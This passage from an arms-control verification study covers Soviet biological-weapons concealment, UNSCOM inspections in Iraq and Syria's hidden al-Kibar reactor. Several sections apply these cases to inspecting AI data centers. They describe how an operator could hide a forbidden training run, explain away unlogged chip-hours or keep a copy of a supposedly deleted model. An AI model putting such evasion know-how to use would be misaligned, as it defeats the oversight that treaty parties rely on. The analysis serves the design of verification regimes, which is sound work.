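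That was a mistake, because managers had prepared a much better answer. Staff were supposed to admit to the explosions and say they were studying how to protect soldiers from a biological attack. An inspector could dismiss the hammer story on sight, but the defensive story was consistent with the chamber, the marks and the microbes. To disprove it, Davis would have needed documents, samples or an honest witness.

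At Vector the visitors saw steel fermenters larger than any Western drug company would use to make vaccines, and a chamber for testing aerosols of viruses related to smallpox. Technical staff told them that the institute worked on smallpox itself, which senior officials promptly denied. The staff's admission was the most damaging slip of the trip, because the world had eradicated smallpox a decade earlier and only two laboratories were supposed to hold the virus.

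The visitors asked to take air samples and swabs. Alibek replied that he had no instructions about letting samples leave the country, and that they were welcome to wait for an answer. They didn't press him. He and Vector's director had feared that the team would bring equipment that could detect viral DNA and provide "irrefutable evidence" of smallpox. Sampling might therefore have produced the proof that the team didn't get from two days of looking and asking questions.

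In Leningrad, Pasechnik's old institute still had a powerful milling machine that was too heavy to move. An official said it was for grinding salt. Others said the test chambers were for agricultural research.

Both sides counted the trip as a success. Davis had told Alibek over dinner that he didn't believe a word of what he was hearing, and the visits matched what Pasechnik had said about these institutes. Biopreparat reported to Moscow that the delegation was suspicious but could prove nothing. Both sides were right. The visitors had no agreed test for when suspicious equipment counted as a violation, and only limited rights to collect the evidence such a test would need.

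### Alibek's account and its weak points

Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave American officials their first full description of Biopreparat. He confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors, and his account of the tour matches theirs on the quarantine warnings, the explosive chamber and the supposed salt mill. This agreement makes his memoir strong evidence of how the concealment worked. The memoir is less reliable on how many weapons the program produced and on the plans for using them.

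The CIA and the US Department of Defense concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make each year. But Americans who later went to Stepnogorsk to help dismantle the plant there found ten 20,000-liter fermenters, each four stories high. Smithson writes that the building could have made 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months. The capacity was real, but that doesn't show how much the plant had actually produced.

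Alibek's memoir opens with a 1988 meeting about loading anthrax onto SS-18 intercontinental missiles. American intelligence agencies don't believe such a weapon existed, and he had not mentioned it when they questioned him. Specialists also disagree about whether genetically modified strains ever entered the Soviet stockpile or only reached the testing stage.

Some early doubts about Alibek were misplaced. One American scientist dismissed his description of engineered pathogens as fantasy, partly because nobody on the team could see why an army would want to make Ebola worse. Officials began to take him seriously after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the interviews. The team already had a senior witness, but they needed someone who had done similar work to recognize what he was describing.

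### How the trilateral visits ended

In 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, and he ordered the program to stop. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement, which allowed them to visit each other's nonmilitary biological sites at any time. Visits to military sites were to follow.

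The new Russian government did not make inspections much easier. In November 1992 a Russian commission investigated the Leningrad institute, with British and American observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while most of the Russian investigators watched, and the commission found nothing wrong.

In 1993 and 1994, the British and American teams visited production plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk and a veterinary institute at Pokrov, and made a second visit to Obolensk. Two of these sites shared their grounds with other suspicious organizations. Russian officials defined each site by legal ownership, so a neighboring building counted as a different site. The visitors could enter it only by giving up one of their four visits.

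The inspectors still found signs of weapons work at the three new sites, including production halls built to withstand attack, aerosol chambers, and space for weapon-filling lines. Some laboratories also had far stronger containment than their current projects needed. This last sign was useful because inspectors could spot it just by comparing the equipment with the purpose their hosts gave for it, without having to catch anyone making a weapon.

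Russia had insisted on return visits, and in early 1994 its experts chose two plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer. The company was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to step in before it would let them in. Evans Medical, a British vaccine firm, coped much better and, with help from government advisers, satisfied the Russian team that it had never done forbidden work. But the American drug industry remembered Pfizer's experience, and its hostility contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject inspections under the convention.

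Meanwhile, the negotiators argued about "Rules of the Road" for further visits: a two-day limit, the boundaries of a site and objectives that both sides had to approve in advance. Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their own past weapons programs. Russia later gave an account with too little detail to be useful. Russian negotiators also demanded access to American military laboratories overseas. The process stopped in April 1996, when the American secretary of state received a letter from the Russian foreign minister and never answered it.

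No foreign inspector had entered the Ministry of Defense's main biological institutes. Russian officials later went back to claiming that the Soviet program had been defensive. In 2025 the US government assessed that Russia was extensively modernizing the old weapons infrastructure, including the institute at Zagorsk, now called Sergiyev Posad.

### What this implies for a declared data center

Inspectors at a declared data center would find even less to look at. A forbidden training experiment leaves no physical marks like the pitted walls, and an operator could delete the files in less time than it took to find a key at Obolensk. The operator could also say the experiment was meant to cut the cost of a product, which would be as plausible as the claim that the Soviet work was defensive. This supports Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who expect that somebody will always have to judge what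 a capability is for. But computers, unlike fermenters, can provide an attested log of past work. If the log starts before anyone is suspicious, inspectors would know much more about that work than the visitors to Obolensk did, although they would still need a rule for deciding whether it was allowed.

The parties would have to settle that rule before the first visit, along with most of the points the Soviet hosts exploited. Some kinds of computation could count as violations whatever reason the operator gives. For others, the agreement could list mismatches that an operator must explain, such as a center that supposedly answers customers' questions but has the fast connections between chips that large training runs need. The agreement should define a site by shared power and networks, because ownership is easy to rearrange, and it should let inspectors copy logs and test models without asking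 permission during the visit. Companies would need protection for their secrets, or they may fight the whole system as Pfizer did. Military data centers are the hardest part. If the agreement exempts them, a government could cheat by moving the work there, and clean results from every civilian site would be poor evidence of compliance.

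## Can inspectors with wide powers defeat active concealment? Iraq from 1991 to 1998

UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq needed almost no permission, unlike the British and American visitors to Biopreparat, who had to ask before taking a swab. An exchange of letters in May 1991 let UNSCOM and the IAEA enter any site without notice and gave Iraq no right to refuse. They could keep documents, question staff, collect samples, install cameras and photograph the country from the air. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), Jonathan Tucker, who served as one of the inspectors, calls this the most intrusive system of international inspection ever put into practice.

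Iraq hid a biological weapons program from inspectors for four years, despite their wide powers. It also secretly destroyed large quantities of banned weapons, and then couldn't prove that none were left.

### April to July 1991

The Security Council adopted resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. A document dated the next day records a "high-level Committee" instructing Al Atheer, the plant where Iraq was designing a nuclear weapon, on how to hide the plant's purpose. UNSCOM obtained the document only in 1995 and later used it as an example in a briefing on Iraqi deception, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies republished as *Iraq Concealment* (2008). UNSCOM's main claim in the briefing is that the concealment covered every type of banned weapon and was government policy run by senior officials rather than one man's work.

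Iraq's first declarations, later that April, fit this claim. They understated its missiles and chemical weapons and left out its biological weapons. Iraq later said it had 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents at the time. It had also decided to keep two-thirds of its working long-range missiles. Both facts appear in the last full account of its work that UNSCOM gave the Security Council (United Nations, 1999).

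The nuclear program came to light first. Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnets that separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. American analysts had seen the saucer-shaped magnets in photographs but couldn't identify them, partly because the method dated from the 1940s and hardly anyone remembered it. A human source helped explain them. In June 1991 an IAEA team saw trucks taking the magnets to a barracks at Abu Ghraib, just west of Baghdad. Guards kept the team out until the trucks had gone. According to Tucker, American satellites followed the trucks to a military depot at Fallujah, where the inspectors arrived just as the trucks were leaving. The inspectors chased them and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the team got its photographs. According to UNSCOM's briefing, the team took the photographs at Abu Ghraib. Both accounts give the date as 28 June.

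Two days later, by its own admission in 1996, Iraq formed a High Level Committee under Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz to decide what to do with the weapons and equipment it had kept back. On 7 July the committee decided to declare the nuclear program. UNSCOM believed the committee also ordered the secret destruction of weapons that month.

### Destroying some weapons to hide others

Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its banned weapons under international supervision. But in July 1991 Iraq secretly blew up or buried a large quantity of missiles, munitions and equipment. It admitted this "unilateral destruction" in March 1992 and said it had kept no records.

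Secret destruction helped Iraq by leaving less for inspectors to find and by providing an explanation for whatever was missing. Suppose a state owns 100 missile engines, blows up 80 and hides 20. It can then claim to have blown up all 100. Without records, inspectors who dig up the scrap may not be able to tell whether it came from 80 engines or 100.

UNSCOM found that in July 1991 Iraqi officials had taken tools and parts for making Scud engines out of a shipment meant for destruction. (Scuds are the Soviet missiles on which Iraq based its own.) The officials gave them to Major Izzadin al-Majid of the Special Republican Guard, who hid them at his villa until March 1992. When UNSCOM learned of this from other sources, Iraq said that the material came from Al Alam, a dry riverbed north of Tikrit, where about ten truckloads had been sent to be destroyed.

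That didn't match what UNSCOM knew about Al Alam. According to its briefing, more than 100 vehicles had gathered there in the first week of July, just after the confrontation over the calutrons. They stayed until the 18th, but nobody saw any destruction until the 22nd. UNSCOM searched government and security offices in the region for records of the convoy and found none. But it learned that convoys controlled by Special Security, the service that protected the leadership, could pass through checkpoints without papers.

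This is good evidence that Iraq's story was false, but much weaker evidence that Iraq still had weapons, because nobody knew what the vehicles had carried or where the loads ended up.

Iraq also falsified the number of missiles it had destroyed. In 1992 it declared 89, but UNSCOM later put the figure at 83. Claiming six extra let Iraq make its totals add up without revealing that it had fired some missiles in undeclared tests and was producing its own engines.

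### How Iraq handled the inspectors

Some of the concealment began before the inspections. According to Tucker, the main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence and no visible power supply, so foreign analysts thought it was unimportant. An underground cable brought electricity from a substation several kilometers away, and the plant needed no fence because it stood inside a large military zone. Iraq had bought the magnets as rough castings from a European foundry and finished them at home, so the supplier did not learn what they were for.

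Iraq took other measures in response to the inspectors. Two weeks before the first biological team reached the laboratory at Salman Pak in August 1991, Iraqi staff demolished the buildings that had held fermenters and a chamber for testing aerosols. They crushed the chamber, took it to a dump and spread fresh soil over the site. When inspectors caught Iraq in a lie, officials admitted only what had been exposed. They tried to work out what UNSCOM already knew and wrote their next declaration to match, so UNSCOM learned little from it. UNSCOM responded by keeping some of its findings to itself.

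Iraqi agents also bugged inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, listened to their radios and got jobs in UNSCOM's Baghdad organization. Teams that needed a helicopter had to give 15 hours' notice so that Iraq could stand down its air defenses. The teams named a large block of airspace instead of a destination, but this still gave Iraq a useful hint about where they were going.

Early surprise inspections revealed a lot about Iraq's nuclear and missile programs, but after 1992 they repeatedly found nothing. Tucker attributes this partly to leaks, with some reason, since some sites looked as if staff had cleaned them out just before the inspectors arrived. But inspectors would also have found nothing if there had been nothing to hide, and it was hard to tell from an empty site which explanation was right.

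Permanent monitoring worked somewhat better. By 1995 UNSCOM had cameras, air samplers and tagged equipment at factories across the country, and a resident staff who visited without warning. That year the cameras showed workers still running machines that UNSCOM had ordered them to stop using. But in 1993 and 1994 Iraq had secretly tried to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scud missiles, using people and factories that UNSCOM was monitoring.

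### Seventeen tons of growth medium

UNSCOM exposed the biological program mainly with import records. Laboratories grow bacteria in growth medium, a mixture of nutrients usually sold as a powder. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, but a weapons plant needs tons. In late 1994 UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tons in 1988 alone. Iraq replied that the medium was for hospital laboratories and that someone had ordered too much by mistake.

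A United Nations report of April 1995 contains UNSCOM's figures, which fit the formula for a material balance given in the introduction. Iraq declared no production or exports, and UNSCOM found about 22 tons still in storage. In tons:

unaccounted for = 39 − 22 − (use + destruction) = 17 − (use + destruction)

By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals used less than 0.2 tons of such media a year, or at most 1.4 tons from 1988 to 1994. That leaves at least 15.6 tons unexplained. This estimate favors Iraq, because it assumes the hospitals used none of the supplies that the health ministry was still buying separately. The 1988 order would have lasted the hospitals about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five.

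The package sizes and types of medium were just as damaging to Iraq's account. Medium spoils soon after the package is opened, so hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals use most and included types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

To explain the gap, Iraq claimed it had sent the missing 17 tons of medium to hospitals in regions where rioters then destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork. Hospitals in places without riots, such as Baghdad, had received none. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them. It later admitted that the hospital story was a cover for medium the weapons program had used. The gap was therefore a rough measure of the program's size.

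The method works only if inspectors can get at least one of the numbers from someone other than the inspected state. In this case, the foreign companies that had sold the medium provided that number. UNSCOM had promised such companies confidentiality because most were reluctant to talk. Some of their governments also feared that the US Congress would punish companies that depended on exports to the United States. In *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, an interview with Arms Control Today, Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman until 1997, defends the confidentiality by comparing it to a journalist's duty to protect sources. He concedes that it did little to deter other suppliers.

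### The animal feed plant at al-Hakam

The most likely destination for the missing medium was al-Hakam, a factory in the desert southwest of Baghdad. Iraq's cover story was that the factory produced single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. Iraq also claimed to make a bacterial pesticide there.

Much about the plant was inconsistent with Iraq's account of it. Its buildings stood far apart, as at a military site. The animal house had fine filters on the air going in and out, which made sense for experiments with infectious diseases but not for feeding trials. Iraq called the plant one of the largest of its kind in the world, yet had never announced it publicly or let a foreign contractor visit, and had given a false destination when buying a fermenter for it. A dryer on the pesticide line could make particles too fine to settle on crops and small enough for people to breathe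 deep into their lungs.

In 1990 the plant had produced about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and more than 8,000 liters of anthrax. Iraq had accepted the danger to its workers and built the production area without the safety barriers that a Western laboratory would use for anthrax. According to Tucker, many inspectors concluded from the missing barriers that nobody could have made weapons there.

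By early 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras at al-Hakam, but they couldn't show what had happened there five years earlier. The plant was by then making a little animal feed, mostly from brewery waste, to look like a civilian facility. UNSCOM blew up the plant in June 1996.

### The admission of July 1995

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, but it still denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM attributed the admission to Iraq's failure to explain the growth medium. That seems to be part of the reason, but Iraq also hoped to get the economic sanctions lifted in return. Aziz had offered to deal with the biological question if UNSCOM gave a good enough report on missiles and chemical weapons.

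UNSCOM nearly gave him what he wanted. In June Ekeus had reported that Iraq had done most of what the resolution required in those two areas, a conclusion based on Iraqi declarations that turned out to be false. UNSCOM was persistent and had unusual powers, and it had detected one hidden program, but it was about to accept a misleading account of two others.

### Hussein Kamal and the chicken farm

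Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs for years. He left Baghdad for Jordan on 7 August 1995, three days after Iraq had handed over a "full, final and complete" account of its biological program. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), which includes UNSCOM's report for that October, describes what followed. Iraq invited Ekeus back and blamed Kamal for hiding everything from his colleagues. On 17 August it withdrew its account and admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Over the following weeks it also acknowledged building its own Scud-type engines and having a much larger program for the nerve agent VX than it had declared.

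On 20 August Ekeus complained in public that he still hadn't received any documents. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested stopping at a farm that he said had belonged to Kamal. The team found about 150 boxes there in a locked chicken house. The boxes held well over half a million pages, mostly on the nuclear program, as well as films, computer disks and missile parts. Iraq had always said that it had destroyed such papers in 1991.

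Iraq, not Kamal, led UNSCOM to the farm, apparently because it expected him to talk and wanted to act before he did. Ekeus interviewed Kamal in Amman two days later for about three hours. Tucker repeats a report in *Der Spiegel* that Kamal recognized Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own spies and refused to speak in front of him. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) lists someone from the Jordanian royal court as the interpreter, which is consistent with that story. Kamal told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons and that no banned weapons were left. They had little reason to believe him, since he had spent four years deceiving them.

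The boxes contained the Al Atheer document, with its orders from a committee, which undermined the claim that Kamal had acted alone. They were also incomplete, with nothing from the headquarters of the agency that ran the programs or from the defense ministry's archives. Iraq admitted that in 1991 site directors had packed their most important papers and handed them to the special security organizations, without written orders or receipts. UNSCOM concluded that more of these papers must still exist.

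The inspectors deserve more credit for uncovering some of these secrets than others. Before Kamal fled, they had established that Iraq made biological agents. They learned about the filled warheads, the engines and the scale of the VX work only because he, a senior official, defected. The biological finding gives some support to Baker's confidence in broad inspection powers, but the dependence on a defector for the rest suggests that such powers may not be enough when the whole government is cooperating in the deception.

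### Searching for the people who hid things

After the farm, UNSCOM started to investigate the concealment itself. If the same few organizations had moved documents and missile parts around for years, inspectors might learn more by following those organizations than by searching one warehouse after another. Ekeus told Arms Control Today that a government trusts only its most loyal people with such work, and that regular moves create patterns. UNSCOM asked for the committee's minutes, the orders to the Special Republican Guard and the report of Iraq's own inquiry into Kamal's defection. Iraq said these papers didn't exist.

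So the inspectors went where they thought the papers and the people were, and Iraq kept them waiting outside. Iraq had given way in two earlier standoffs. In September 1991 soldiers held an IAEA team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because it wouldn't give up documents on nuclear weapon design. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the agriculture ministry for 17 days, and gave way after the Security Council threatened military action.

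In March 1996 an inspection team waited 18 hours to enter the irrigation ministry. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, acknowledged that any incriminating papers had probably gone by then. Inspectors found an incinerator burning inside. Iraq's UN ambassador replied, when asked about it, "Every building has some kind of smoke coming out." That June Iraq declared five military bases closed to inspectors, then backed down after about two weeks.

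A right of immediate access is much less useful if the host can delay the team for a day. Inspectors couldn't force their way in and could only complain to the Security Council, whose members were increasingly divided. UNSCOM admits in its briefing that these inspections produced more circumstantial evidence, at a "considerable political cost", but never settled the matter.

Another drawback of the new approach was that it gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors out whether or not it was hiding weapons, because the organizations suspected of hiding them also guarded Saddam Hussein. Iraq also accused the inspectors of spying, and UNSCOM's close work with national intelligence services made the accusation more believable. This is much like the loop Daley describes, in which each demand for more proof makes the inspected state more guarded.

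One search in 1998 uncovered a "Biological Activities Staff" inside the Special Security Organization. According to *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter 2000), the unit tested the food of Saddam Hussein and other leaders, though its name sounded like exactly what UNSCOM was looking for. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, had led many of these searches.

Some of the late searches did find evidence. In July 1998 an inspector found a document that recorded how many chemical weapons Iraq had used in the 1980s. It implied that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it claimed, so about 6,000 more might have been left in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from her team and refused to return it. In August Iraq stopped cooperating with searches for past weapons. The inspectors left in December, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for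 three days, and UNSCOM never went back.

### What the accounts could and couldn't settle

By then UNSCOM had nearly completed the material balance for one type of weapon, long-range missiles. Iraq had imported 819 of them, and the supplier had given UNSCOM its delivery figures and the serial numbers of the engines. The 1999 United Nations document breaks down the 819 missiles as follows.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
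|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some firings |
| Used in tests, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some tests |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of nearly all |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM inspectors were present |
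| Destroyed in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | UNSCOM dug up the remains and identified 83 engines |

The rows add up to 819 missiles, and UNSCOM considered 817 of them accounted for. UNSCOM could do this even though Iraq had destroyed many of the missiles in secret, because missile engines are large, numbered metal objects and someone outside Iraq knew how many there had been.

Biological agents have none of these advantages. A plant can make more from a few kilograms of powder, and workers can later pour the agent down a drain. UNSCOM had to work with accounts like Iraq's for peptone, an ingredient of growth medium. Iraq declared that it had bought 1,500 kilograms, used 45, lost 705 and had 750 left. These figures add up exactly, but UNSCOM thought that someone had chosen the size of the loss to make them do so. It had reason to believe that the theft Iraq blamed for most of the loss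 never happened. It also knew of purchases that Iraq had left out, and estimated that at least 1,100 kilograms were missing.

In total, at least a little over two tons of the main ingredients were missing, far below the 1995 figure of 17 tons. But the missing 520 kilograms of yeast extract alone was enough to grow 26,000 liters of anthrax, about three times what Iraq said it had ever made. UNSCOM wrote that it had no confidence that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agents.

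### The weapons that weren't there

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that it still had chemical and biological weapons and was making more. UNSCOM had reported only that it couldn't verify what had happened to certain materials. When they argued for war, American and British officials often treated those materials as weapons that Iraq possessed.

The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found none of the alleged stockpiles, only a small number of chemical munitions from before 1991. It found no conclusive evidence that Iraq kept smallpox, and no direct evidence that Iraq grew anthrax after 1991 with the growth medium it had learned to make. The group suspected that Iraq hoped to restart its biological program.

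So Iraq had been telling the truth about the main point, at least in its last years under inspection. It could not prove this, and its reputation for lying was only part of the reason.

The evidence that would have cleared Iraq no longer existed, or Iraq would not produce it. No neutral observer had watched Iraq destroy its weapons in 1991. Iraq said that someone had given the order to destroy the biological weapons orally and that no one could remember the date. It had few production records, so its officials estimated how much agent they had made, estimated how much growth medium that would have taken, and declared the result. The Iraqi government may not have known the true figures itself.

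When inspectors did find physical evidence, it contradicted Iraq's declarations. Iraq had said that it filled five warheads with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin, but UNSCOM found traces of anthrax on fragments of at least seven. Iraqi officials then suggested that they might have filled 16 with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin. This could have been a new lie or an honest attempt to reconstruct a hurried operation from seven years earlier, but given Iraq's record, UNSCOM could hardly assume it was honest.

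More fundamentally, the gaps showed that Iraq's account was incomplete, but no further calculation could show whether Iraq had kept the missing material or destroyed it. The same 520 kilograms of yeast extract would be missing whether Iraq had kept them or burned them in 1991 without writing anything down.

Iraq's obstruction, too, could have had reasons other than keeping weapons. Iraq also had its earlier lies, its purchasing networks and the movements of its leader to hide. In 1997 Ekeus reasonably inferred that Iraq was trying to keep some biological agents and VX, because a government that had really given up its weapons could have settled everything in about six months.

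In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosing everything, and only Iraq controlled the information. This rule is generally sensible, because if inspectors had to prove guilt, a state could win by hiding things well. But it did not cover a state that had destroyed the proof that it had disarmed.

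In 2000, Ritter proposed that inspectors stop trying to account for every shell and instead ask whether Iraq could still make or use such weapons in militarily significant amounts. By that test, he argued, Iraq had been disarmed since about 1997. UNSCOM had destroyed its main factories, any old nerve agent had probably decayed, and years of monitoring had found no sign of new production. He was arguing for a deal to lift the sanctions, and he played down some awkward evidence, such as mustard gas in a dozen recovered shells that was still 94–97% pure after seven years. He was right that Iraq had been disarmed by that test. However, the test depends on inspectors staying in the country, and they had been gone for 18 months when he wrote.

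### Missing computing time and deleted models

Inspectors could draw up a similar balance for the computing done at a declared data center. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the attested logs account for 90% of them, 720,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for. At the speed and efficiency assumed in the introduction, that is about 10^24 FLOP, the size of training run that MIRI's draft agreement would ban. If the logs accounted for 99%, an operator would need roughly ten months to hide that much computing.

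An operator would probably say that the missing hours were idle time or breakdowns. Iraq made a similar claim about its fermenters, saying they had stood unused for lack of spare parts, although UNSCOM had evidence that the parts were available. Inspectors would want separate power readings, since a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one. The parties would also have to agree beforehand on how much unexplained time to tolerate, or any ordinary fault could lead to an accusation.

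Destruction would be harder to verify. A government joining an agreement might have to delete forbidden models and scrap chips. Inspectors can record the chips' serial numbers and watch them being crushed, as UNSCOM could with missile engines. But watching someone delete a model proves very little, because a hidden copy may fit on a few drives. Ritter's test doesn't help much either. He could disregard some old weapons because they decay and a serious attack takes many of them, but a stored model can be kept indefinitely, and one copy is enough to make more.

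An agreement could at least keep honest governments out of Iraq's position. It could forbid them to delete models or scrap chips without a witness, and require them to preserve training records from before the agreement began. It could also allow them time to correct a false first declaration without punishment. Iraq had 15 days to declare everything, and whenever it corrected its declaration after that, it was also admitting a violation.

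## Does finding one secret site reveal the rest? Syria's al-Kibar reactor

The inspectors in Iraq could enter almost any site they chose. In Syria, the IAEA got one visit, in June 2008, to a site where Israel had bombed a building and Syria had buried the ruins. The agency concluded that the building had been a nuclear reactor. A reactor needs fuel, so there also had to be uranium and a plant to turn it into fuel rods. Inspectors first saw the rods in August 2026, almost 19 years after the bombing and 20 months after the government that hid them had fallen.

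### A reactor in a canyon

Al-Kibar lies in the desert near the Euphrates, in eastern Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. Construction probably began in 2001. The reactor was a type that runs on natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry off the heat. Some of the neutrons turn uranium into plutonium, which a separate reprocessing plant can extract for weapons. *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, an overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts the reactor's alleged capacity at enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

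Only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. In April 2008 American intelligence officials explained why they thought it had helped with al-Kibar (transcript in Federation of American Scientists, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). They believed the two countries had begun to cooperate on nuclear matters as early as 1997. Senior staff from Yongbyon, the North Korean complex whose reactor al-Kibar resembled, visited Syria several times before construction started. North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site in 2002, and a cargo from North Korea probably went to al-Kibar in 2006.

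The Syrians built the reactor in a canyon and raised an earth wall to block the view from the canyon floor. At first the building had the same outline as the reactor building at Yongbyon. Once the main hall was complete, workers added thin outer walls and a light false roof to make it look like a large, plain box. Cooling was harder to disguise, because a reactor produces a lot of heat. Syria planned to pump river water up the canyon to an underground tank, pass it through heat exchangers and return it to the Euphrates through a second pipe. The site had no power lines, since the reactor wasn't designed to produce electricity, and no visible air defenses that would have suggested it was important.

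Syria also limited what its own people knew. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), drawing on the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, describes how Mohammed Suleiman, an adviser to President Bashar al-Assad, ran the program. Suleiman expected Israel to intercept electronic messages, so he sent sensitive ones on paper, in sealed envelopes, by motorcycle courier. Even senior army officers didn't know about the reactor. A former director at Syria's military research center recalled that specialists went to the site for particular jobs and learned only about those jobs. A technician who defected could therefore have described one part of the reactor without knowing where the fuel came from.

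### What satellites showed, and what they couldn't

American agencies learned of contacts between North Korea and Syria before they found the building. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know of a site. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region. Analysts then searched satellite pictures of the region and found a large unidentified building near the river. The only good older pictures showed it with its exterior already finished. Analysts could see no heavy electrical supply, no large ventilation system and, most importantly, no cooling system.

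Satellites had found the building only after other intelligence had narrowed the search, and their pictures couldn't show what it was for. In the spring of 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. These photographs showed the reactor vessel's steel liner and the pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, which closely matched Yongbyon's.

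A photograph of a reactor could come from anywhere, so analysts had to tie these to al-Kibar. They traced the details outward from a crawl space to a wall, then to a window with a ventilation duct coming out of it, and found the same window and duct in the satellite pictures, along with matching doors and other openings. This is much better evidence than a resemblance between two buildings, because a forger would have had to reproduce the layout of a real building in the Syrian desert.

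Israel seems to have obtained the photographs from a computer. Al Majalla summarizes a 2012 account by David Makovsky, in which Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007 and copied his files in less than an hour while he was at an IAEA meeting. A book describes Israeli agents breaking into a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel, but it dates this to July, too late to explain what Israel's prime minister saw on 8 March. Amos Yadlin, who then led Israeli military intelligence, has mentioned only "an operation with a Syrian scientist".

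Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, later claimed that the United States would soon have recognized the reactor without this help. In spring 2007 Syria laid pipes to the Euphrates for a massive cooling system, and Hayden thought these would have left little doubt. Jeffrey Lewis, who reprints the remarks in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), is suspicious of the account because it credits the agency with such good judgment. Hayden may be right about the pipes, but CIA analysts had also considered a power plant and a water treatment works, which need pipes too, and the pipes are easier to interpret after seeing photographs of the reactor. Even by Hayden's account, the most revealing feature appeared only months before the reactor could have started.

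### The cleanup

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor early on 6 September 2007, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel. By the middle of the month, crews were removing equipment, often at night or under tarpaulins. On 10 October they blew up the rest of the building. By late October they had covered the debris with earth, and they later put a light metal building over it. They also began connecting the site's pumps to a water treatment plant a few kilometers away, which would have given Syria an innocent explanation for the pumps.

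The demolition revealed more than the intact building had. The explosives removed the light walls but left the most heavily reinforced concrete standing, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers. Their positions matched a computer model that American analysts had made from the photographs, which was a useful second check because the Syrians themselves had exposed the structures.

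Syria denied the allegations. It said that the building had been an ordinary military one, so its safeguards agreement didn't apply. The IAEA replied that the agreement made no exception for military sites. Syria also said that its reported attempts to buy graphite were for civilian purposes, and it reminded people of what the United States had claimed about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

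That argument was more persuasive than it should have been, because for seven months the public case against Syria consisted mostly of leaks. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies satellite pictures of nuclear sites, cautiously supported the reactor theory in October 2007. Joseph Cirincione, a nonproliferation expert, was skeptical. So was Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, which received no evidence from Israel or the United States until April 2008. Their doubts were reasonable given what they had seen. After the photographs came out, the more serious doubts were about the reactor's purpose. Even American officials were less confident that it was for weapons than that it was a reactor, because they had found no reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium.

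IAEA inspectors reached al-Kibar on 23 June 2008, nine and a half months after the strike. By then, according to NTI, the Syrians had bulldozed much of a neighboring hill over the remains. The inspectors still took environmental samples. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) reports that these contained a significant number of "anthropogenic natural uranium particles", meaning uranium that people had chemically processed but not enriched.

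### Why the dust survived

Working with uranium releases tiny particles that stick to gloves, shoes and tools, settle on surfaces and get into the soil. A gram of uranium metal, ground into cubes a thousandth of a millimeter wide, would make about 50 billion particles. A cleanup crew that removed 99.9999% of them would leave 50,000 behind, and a laboratory can identify uranium from individual particles.

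Waiting doesn't help the crew either, because natural uranium has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years. Explosives and bulldozers scatter the particles without destroying them. To clean a site, a state would have to remove every contaminated surface and all the affected soil without getting dust on the trucks. That is a very large job, and satellite images might reveal it.

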